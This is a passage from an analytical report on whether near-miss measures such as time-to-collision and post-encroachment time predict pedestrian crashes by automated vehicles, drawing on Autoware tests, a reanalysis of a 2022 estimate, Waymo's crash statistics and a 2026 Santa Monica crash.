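In 99 of the 150 runs at the marked crossing, PET was at least 5 seconds or the vehicle had not entered the pedestrian's path by the end of the test. PET was below 1 second in six runs, but those values are difficult to reconcile with the reported distances. The vehicle reportedly stayed at least 4.48 metres from the conflict area while the pedestrian was in it, but at 5 metres per second it could travel only 3 metres in 0.6 seconds, the lowest reported PET. The PET and distance measurements probably used different boundaries for the conflict area.

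Away from the crossing, the vehicle braked too late and often too gently. It hit the pedestrian in 21 of 27 runs even in the easiest group, where braking at less than 2 metres per second squared would have been enough. Liu and colleagues give a braking delay for only 38 of the 99 runs, which suggests that in many others the vehicle never braked before impact.

The failure lay in how the software predicted the pedestrian's movement or planned its response. Missed detections could not have caused it, because the researchers had simplified the test by bypassing the vehicle's sensors and giving the software the exact position of every road user.

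The 79% comes from cases the researchers chose for their difficulty, so it is not a crash rate for ordinary traffic. It also does not describe every automated vehicle, since Liu and colleagues note that Autoware may not match commercial systems such as Waymo's. On the physical track, they also tested a Tesla with Full Self-Driving, which requires a supervising driver. It stopped for a child-sized dummy away from a crossing in all five trials, but five successes would still be fairly likely if the system failed in a quarter of such cases.

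The test does show that long PETs at marked crossings cannot be generalised to the rest of the road. A team that filmed Autoware only at the marked crossing, as researchers filmed the Italian shuttles, would have seen a vehicle that seemed excessively cautious and would have missed the situation in which the collisions happened.

TTC and PET also gave conflicting ratings of the same runs. In all six runs where the vehicle yielded away from the crossing, Liu and colleagues classed minimum TTC as "aggressive", their most dangerous category, but classed PET, at 4.7 to 6.1 seconds, as conservative or ultra-conservative. The vehicle had braked late and then waited a long time, much like the driver in the earlier example of an emergency stop.

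### Reaction time and the choice of threshold

A fixed TTC threshold assumes something about how quickly the driver reacts and how hard the vehicle brakes. For a pedestrian standing in the vehicle's path, the TTC needed to stop in time is

required TTC = reaction time + speed ÷ (2 × braking rate)

The table applies this formula to some assumed values.

| Vehicle | Speed | Reaction time | Braking | Required TTC |
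|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-driven car | 50 km/h | 1.0 s | 7 m/s² | 2.0 s |
| Automated car that responds quickly | 50 km/h | 0.3 s | 7 m/s² | 1.3 s |
| Automated car that responds late | 50 km/h | 1.5 s | 7 m/s² | 2.5 s |
| Automated shuttle with gentle braking | 18 km/h | 0.3 s | 2 m/s² | 1.6 s |

With a TTC of 1.5 seconds, the quick-responding automated car could stop, but the human driver could not. The shuttle could not stop either if its settings limited it to gentle braking, despite its low speed and short reaction time. The usual 1.5-second threshold therefore corresponds to a different level of danger for each vehicle.

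An automated vehicle's reaction time varies, so replacing the human reaction time with a single shorter value would not solve the problem. Autoware took 0.6 to 1.5 seconds to brake for a pedestrian at a marked crossing and up to 3.1 seconds for one elsewhere. An automated vehicle may process a sensor reading in a fraction of a second but take much longer to predict that someone will cross.

Liu and colleagues avoid a fixed threshold by comparing each minimum TTC with two reference values for the same starting speed and distance. TTC₀ is the minimum that would result if the vehicle braked at once and stopped 4 metres from the pedestrian. TTC₁.₅ is the minimum if it began braking 1.5 seconds later, a typical delay for a surprised human driver, and stopped at the same place. Their score is

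normalised minimum TTC = (ln TTC₀ − ln TTC_min) ÷ (ln TTC₀ − ln TTC₁.₅)

A score of 0 matches the immediate response, and 1 matches the delayed response. Liu and colleagues classify scores of at least 1.5 as aggressive.

If a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead of a vehicle travelling at 5 metres per second, braking at once gives a minimum TTC of 3.20 seconds, and braking after 1.5 seconds gives 2.33 seconds. If the observed minimum is 1.8 seconds, the score is 1.8 and the encounter counts as aggressive, although an analyst using a 1.5-second threshold would not count it as a conflict.

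If the software is supposed to react within half a second, the delayed reference in this example becomes 2.94 seconds. A minimum TTC of 2.33 seconds then scores 3.7 instead of 1, so a response that would be typical of a surprised human is poor by the system's own standard. The choice of reference depends on whether the analyst wants to compare the vehicle with human drivers or check whether it works as designed.

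### When software is designed to keep TTC high

Developers can program an automated vehicle to keep TTC above a chosen value, such as 3 seconds. When the vehicle detects a pedestrian and predicts their movement correctly, it brakes early enough to stay above that value. A high TTC in these encounters confirms that the software worked as intended. The remaining crashes come mainly from situations in which the vehicle failed to detect a pedestrian, misjudged where they were going or could not stop in time.

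This changes the ratio of crashes to near misses that Davis and colleagues describe. In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 human drivers braked only just hard enough to avoid a crash, and one braked too weakly and crashed. Suppose an automated system faces the same situation 1,000 times, leaves a wide margin in 998, brakes only just hard enough in one and fails to brake in one. It has one near miss instead of 100, but still one crash. An analyst who applied the human ratio to the system's near misses would conclude that it was a hundred times safer than the human drivers.

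The Michigan runs show a similar gap between success and failure. Whenever Autoware gave way, it kept at least 4.48 metres from the conflict area, and in most of the other runs it hit the pedestrian. The 15 runs in which the vehicle passed just ahead of the pedestrian, with almost no time between them, were warning signs. But a researcher looking only for late, successful braking would have found few cases between a comfortable margin and a collision.

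Missed detections may be even harder to find in a sample of near misses. Like the inattentive drivers discussed earlier, they can be too rare to appear in a short recording, but a software fault can affect every vehicle in a fleet at once, whereas a driver's lapse affects only one. A software update can also suddenly change the relation between near misses and crashes, so data from the previous version may no longer apply.

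Researchers can look for such failures by testing situations that are likely to cause them. *Enhancing Safety in Automated Ports* (2026), a virtual-reality study, found that containers blocking the view significantly shortened PET between pedestrians and automated vehicles. Rain, darkness and time pressure had no significant effect. The experiment measured how people moved and did not test real sensors, but researchers could use the same layouts to test both.

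The time at which the vehicle starts braking may be more useful than its minimum TTC. Identifying the start of an evasive action is often difficult with video software, but an automated vehicle can record its braking commands exactly. Comparing those commands with an independent record of when the pedestrian stepped out would reveal a slow response, even if hard braking later produced an acceptable minimum TTC.

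A very low TTC is still informative when it occurs. For a human driver, a value of 1 second may reflect a deliberate choice to pass close behind a pedestrian. For a vehicle programmed to stay above 3 seconds, the same value means that the pedestrian acted unexpectedly, the measurement was wrong or the system failed. Developers can investigate each event without waiting for enough of them to estimate a rate.

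## Do near-miss estimates agree with the crash record of automated vehicles?

A 2022 estimate based on near misses put the pedestrian collision rate of automated vehicles at 2.3 to 5.5 per million kilometres. Waymo's driverless taxis have since recorded about 0.016 pedestrian injury crashes per million kilometres. The two figures come from different vehicles and count different events. The estimate is also too uncertain, and its published parameters too inconsistent, to test whether near misses predict crashes.

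### An estimate from 129 kilometres of driving

Alozi and Hussein (2022), in *Evaluating the safety of autonomous vehicle–pedestrian interactions*, fitted extreme value models to encounters between pedestrians and the cars that recorded the nuScenes and Lyft datasets. The recordings lasted 5.5 hours and covered 129 km of city streets in Boston, Singapore and Palo Alto. Two models used post-encroachment time (PET) and two used time-to-collision (TTC), and one model in each pair included covariates for turning movements, speeds and location.

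| Model | Threshold | Exceedances | Collisions per million km | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PET | 1.85 s | 31 | 4.0 | 0–17.4 |
| TTC | 1.75 s | 137 | 5.5 | 0–25.9 |
| PET with covariates | 1.80 s | 29 | 2.3 | 0–11.3 |
| TTC with covariates | 1.60 s | 112 | 3.7 | 0.05–14.6 |

Alozi and Hussein called the risk alarming. For comparison, they cited 0.21 pedestrian collisions per million km for automated vehicles tested in California from 2014 to 2019, and 0.96 for all traffic in Vancouver from 2009 to 2013. They attributed part of the difference to the California cars also driving on highways, where there are few pedestrians. Test drivers in California also prevented some collisions by taking over.

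Road type clearly affects the rate, so a rate per kilometre means little without knowing which roads it covers. The article also cites rates of 0.026 for Florida and 0.081 for Texas. Vancouver's rate is 37 times Florida's, although people were driving in both Vancouver and Florida.

All four intervals are wide enough to include both comparison rates, and three include zero. At California's rate, a fleet would have one pedestrian collision every 4.8 million km, about 37,000 times the distance in the recordings.

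It is also doubtful that the estimate describes automated driving. Alozi writes that the datasets came from fleets that travelled mostly in automated mode, but, as explained earlier, people drove the nuScenes cars. Those cars supplied 64% of the distance, 86% of the PET values and 90% of the TTC values.

### Recomputing the risk

The published parameters do not reproduce the published risks. For the PET model without covariates, Alozi gives a scale of 0.181 and a shape of −0.194. The expression in brackets in the tail formula is then

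1 − 0.194 × 1.85 ÷ 0.181 = −0.98

The result is negative, so the probability of a collision is zero, not the published 0.0005. The printed parameters also imply that no PET could be shorter than 0.92 seconds, but the shortest observed PETs were 0.09 seconds for nuScenes and 0.28 seconds for Lyft.

The TTC model without covariates has a scale of 0.049 and a shape of 0.233. With these values, the probability that an exceedance is a crash is 0.00007. Since 137 of the 652 conflicts were exceedances, the probability of a crash per conflict is 0.000015, about a fiftieth of the published figure.

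The models with covariates are harder to check because the scale depends on the speeds and location of each encounter. But these models calculate the logarithm of the scale by adding the covariate terms to an intercept. Every printed coefficient is positive, so the intercept alone gives a minimum scale and therefore a minimum risk.

| Model | Published risk per conflict | Risk from the printed parameters |
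|---|---|---|
| PET | 0.0005 | 0 |
| TTC | 0.0007 | 0.000015 |
| PET with covariates | 0.0003 | at least 0.023 |
| TTC with covariates | 0.0005 | at least 0.038 |

A printing error might explain part of this. In both models without covariates, a scale about three times the printed one would give roughly the published risk. That would not explain the models with covariates, whose minimum risks are almost 80 times the published ones.

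The number of TTC conflicts also varies within the article. The table describing the data lists 572, the text implies 578, and the table of results gives 652.

Even if the published risks were right, the conversion into collisions leaves out the number of conflicts, as it did for Bellevue. Including all 183 conflicts would raise the first PET model's estimate from 4.0 to about 740 collisions per million km. At that rate, a car would have roughly a one-in-ten chance of hitting a pedestrian during the 5.5 hours of recordings.

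### Waymo's crash record

Waymo provides the largest record for comparison because it publishes both its crashes and its driverless mileage. It reports 271.3 million miles (437 million km) without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Over that distance, its vehicles were in seven pedestrian crashes with a reported injury. Waymo calculates that human drivers would have had 93 such crashes over the same distance in the same areas, so its vehicles had 93% fewer.

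An earlier peer-reviewed study covered 56.7 million miles (91 million km), and eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* reports that it found 92% fewer pedestrian crashes. The later figure includes those miles, so it is not independent confirmation, but it shows that the difference persisted as the fleet grew.

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, made a separate comparison for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers. They read the federal crash reports for 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident to the police. They found one pedestrian crash that met this test involving a Waymo vehicle in about 50 million driverless miles (80 million km). At the human rate, there would have been about four. Waymo's rate was 0.24 times the human rate, but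 the 95% interval runs from 0.03 to 1.69, so this comparison alone cannot rule out that Waymo's rate was higher.

The table puts the main rates in the same unit. The intervals for Waymo's rates use the exact Poisson method on the crash counts.

| Vehicles | What counts | Roads | Per million km | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-miss estimate (2022) | any predicted collision | city streets | 2.3–5.5 | from 0–0.05 to 11–26 |
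| Automated test vehicles, California, 2014–2019 | reported pedestrian collisions | streets and highways | 0.21 | not given |
| All traffic, Vancouver, 2009–2013 | vehicle–pedestrian collisions | city roads | 0.96 | not given |
| Waymo, through June 2026 | any reported injury | surface streets | 0.016 | 0.006–0.033 |
| Waymo's human benchmark | any injury, corrected for under-reporting | surface streets | 0.21 | not given |
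| Waymo, 2021–2024 (Teoh and colleagues) | probably or possibly reportable to police | no interstates or freeways | 0.012 | 0.0003–0.07 |
| Human drivers, 2021–2024 (Teoh and colleagues) | reported to police | no interstates or freeways | 0.052 | not given |

The near-miss estimates are 140 to 340 times Waymo's injury rate. Part of the gap exists because the models predict any contact with a pedestrian, and most contacts cause little harm. But even if Waymo had ten contacts for every injury crash, the lowest estimate would be about 14 times its contact rate. The cars and software also differ, so this comparison does not directly test the 2022 models.

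### Two human benchmarks, four times apart

The human crash rate that Waymo uses is about four times the one from Teoh and colleagues. One reason is that Waymo assumes police records miss 32% of injury crashes and raises the benchmark accordingly. Without that correction, human drivers would be expected to have about 63 pedestrian injury crashes instead of 93, and Waymo's reduction in these crashes would be 89%.

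Most of the remaining difference probably comes from location. Waymo weights its benchmark towards the parts of each city where its vehicles drive most, which tend to be dense. Teoh and colleagues use whole urban areas, including suburbs with few pedestrians. In their data, 48% of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph (40 km/h) or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. They could not adjust for this because mileage by speed limit was unavailable.

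As a rough check, the lower benchmark of 0.052 per million km would predict about 23 pedestrian crashes over Waymo's 437 million km. Waymo had seven, and the upper end of the interval for that count is about 14. The size of the reduction therefore depends heavily on the benchmark, but Waymo had fewer pedestrian crashes than predicted even with the lower one.

Both benchmarks include drivers who were drunk, tired or looking at a phone, so they show how Waymo compares with human drivers overall, not with sober, attentive ones.

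A common objection to comparing injury rates is that driverless cars often travel empty, so fewer people can be hurt in a crash. Teoh and colleagues found no one aboard in 48% of Waymo's driverless crashes that were serious enough to report. The objection hardly applies to pedestrian injuries, because an empty car can injure a pedestrian as easily as a full one.

### What counts as a pedestrian crash

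Operators of automated vehicles must report many incidents that a human driver would never mention to the police. From 2021 to 2024, federal reports included 39 crashes in which an automated vehicle and a pedestrian made contact. This count covers all operators and includes vehicles with test drivers. Teoh and colleagues judged only six of the crashes serious enough that someone might have reported them to the police. Comparing all 39 with police-reported crashes involving human drivers would make automated vehicles look far more dangerous than they were.

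Waymo counts a crash only if something touched its vehicle. If a Waymo stopped for a pedestrian and another driver overtook it and hit the pedestrian, the crash would not count, even though the Waymo's behaviour might have contributed.

In other cases, another vehicle hits the pedestrian before they come into contact with the automated vehicle. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) describes a death in Dallas in August 2026, after the period that Waymo's figures cover. A car struck the man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane. Teoh and colleagues mention a similar crash in which another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a car operated by Cruise, which then dragged them. No earlier near miss between the pedestrian and the automated vehicle would have given warning of either crash.

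### Federal reports without mileage

Federal crash reports cover every operator of automated vehicles in the United States, but they do not include mileage. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) identified 2,450 separate crashes of all kinds in reports up to August 2026, about two-thirds of which happened after 2024. Without mileage, the reports cannot show whether this increase reflects more driving or worse driving. The property-damage threshold for reporting a crash also rose in June 2025, so counts before and after that date are not directly comparable.

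The raw files need careful cleaning because many of their 3,773 filings are updates or duplicate reports of the same crash. Companies also code driverless operation differently. Waymo enters "none" for the operator of a driverless car, while Cruise entered a remote operator. Jang found that selecting only "none" for 2021 to 2024 leaves 455 Waymo crashes and one from another company.

Teoh and colleagues found three pedestrian crashes in driverless operation that were serious enough to report, two involving Cruise and one involving Waymo. Selecting "none" by mistake would leave only the Waymo crash. Even with the right selection, we cannot tell which company was safer, because the comparison lacks Cruise's mileage.

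Sorting crashes by their written descriptions also misses some. Jang used a language model to judge whether each description met the threshold for reporting to the police. The model rejected 8.3% of crashes recorded in the structured data as causing injury, nearly always because the description did not mention the injury.

### A child between stopped cars

One recent crash illustrates what TTC could and could not have revealed. On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the Waymo was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) in a 25 mph zone. The girl got out of a car queuing in the opposite lane and crossed quickly between it and a large SUV. The Waymo braked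 but hit her near its right headlight. She had come from its left, so she had already crossed most of its width. She had minor injuries.

KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports that, according to Waymo, the car had slowed to under 6 mph (10 km/h) before impact. That speed and the car's speed before braking are enough to estimate how late the braking began. If the car braked steadily at 7 metres per second squared and hit the child at 6 mph, it began braking 3.6 metres before the point of impact, when TTC was about 0.48 seconds. At a gentler 5 metres per second squared, the distance would be 5.1 metres and TTC 0.67 seconds. Both TTC values are far below the usual threshold of 1.5 seconds.

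TTC would therefore have shown that the situation was critical once braking began, but not whether the software reacted quickly. That depends on when the girl first became visible, which is not in the published accounts. A TTC computed from the car's own sensors would have been undefined while the SUV hid her.

TTC also says little about whether the car should have been going more slowly. With the same braking from the same point, the car would have stopped before reaching her at any speed up to

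√(17² − 6²) = 15.9 mph

The braking rate cancels out of this calculation. A school zone with a limit of 15 mph (24 km/h) had ended about 12 metres earlier. If the car had been travelling at 15 mph and had braked at 7 metres per second squared, TTC at the start of braking would have been 0.54 seconds instead of 0.48. The 0.06-second difference is smaller than many measurement errors, but the car would have stopped 40 centimetres short of the girl.

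Waymo claimed that, according to its model, a human driver in the same situation would have hit her at 14 mph (23 km/h) (The Washington Times, 2026). An impact at that speed has more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph. If the human driver had the same initial speed and braked equally hard, braking about 0.3 seconds later would account for the difference.

A faster reaction does not show that the approach was careful enough. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation into whether it was five days after the crash. Its *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) notes other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby. A cautious driver might have slowed before any child appeared. If no child had then run out, neither TTC nor PET would have recorded any benefit from that caution.

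### Near misses and crashes in the same fleet

The best test would compare near misses and crashes in one automated fleet, but no published study appears to have done this. Companies may have done so privately.

The closest published work is *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), which covers 6.1 million miles (9.8 million km) driven with trained test drivers on board. It combines actual collisions with simulated ones, which Waymo calculated would probably have happened if the test driver had not intervened. Waymo uses the frequency of low-severity events to track improvements because they are much more common than serious crashes. But the simulated collisions depend on assumptions about how the software and the other person would have behaved. The paper also does not test whether low TTC or PET values predict real pedestrian crashes.

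A direct test would need the TTC and PET of ordinary encounters, the mileage and the crashes, all broken down by area or software version. Waymo pools most of its results across software versions to have enough data, and its seven pedestrian injury crashes are too few to break down usefully. If two versions had each driven half the distance and one was truly twice as dangerous, the more dangerous version would still have had fewer of the seven crashes about one time in six.

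Public recordings do not yet fill this gap. Alozi lists a 2021 Waymo dataset with 574 hours of road users' movements, about a hundred times as much as the 2022 estimate used. But Waymo drove almost all of its driverless miles after that dataset appeared, using later versions of its software.
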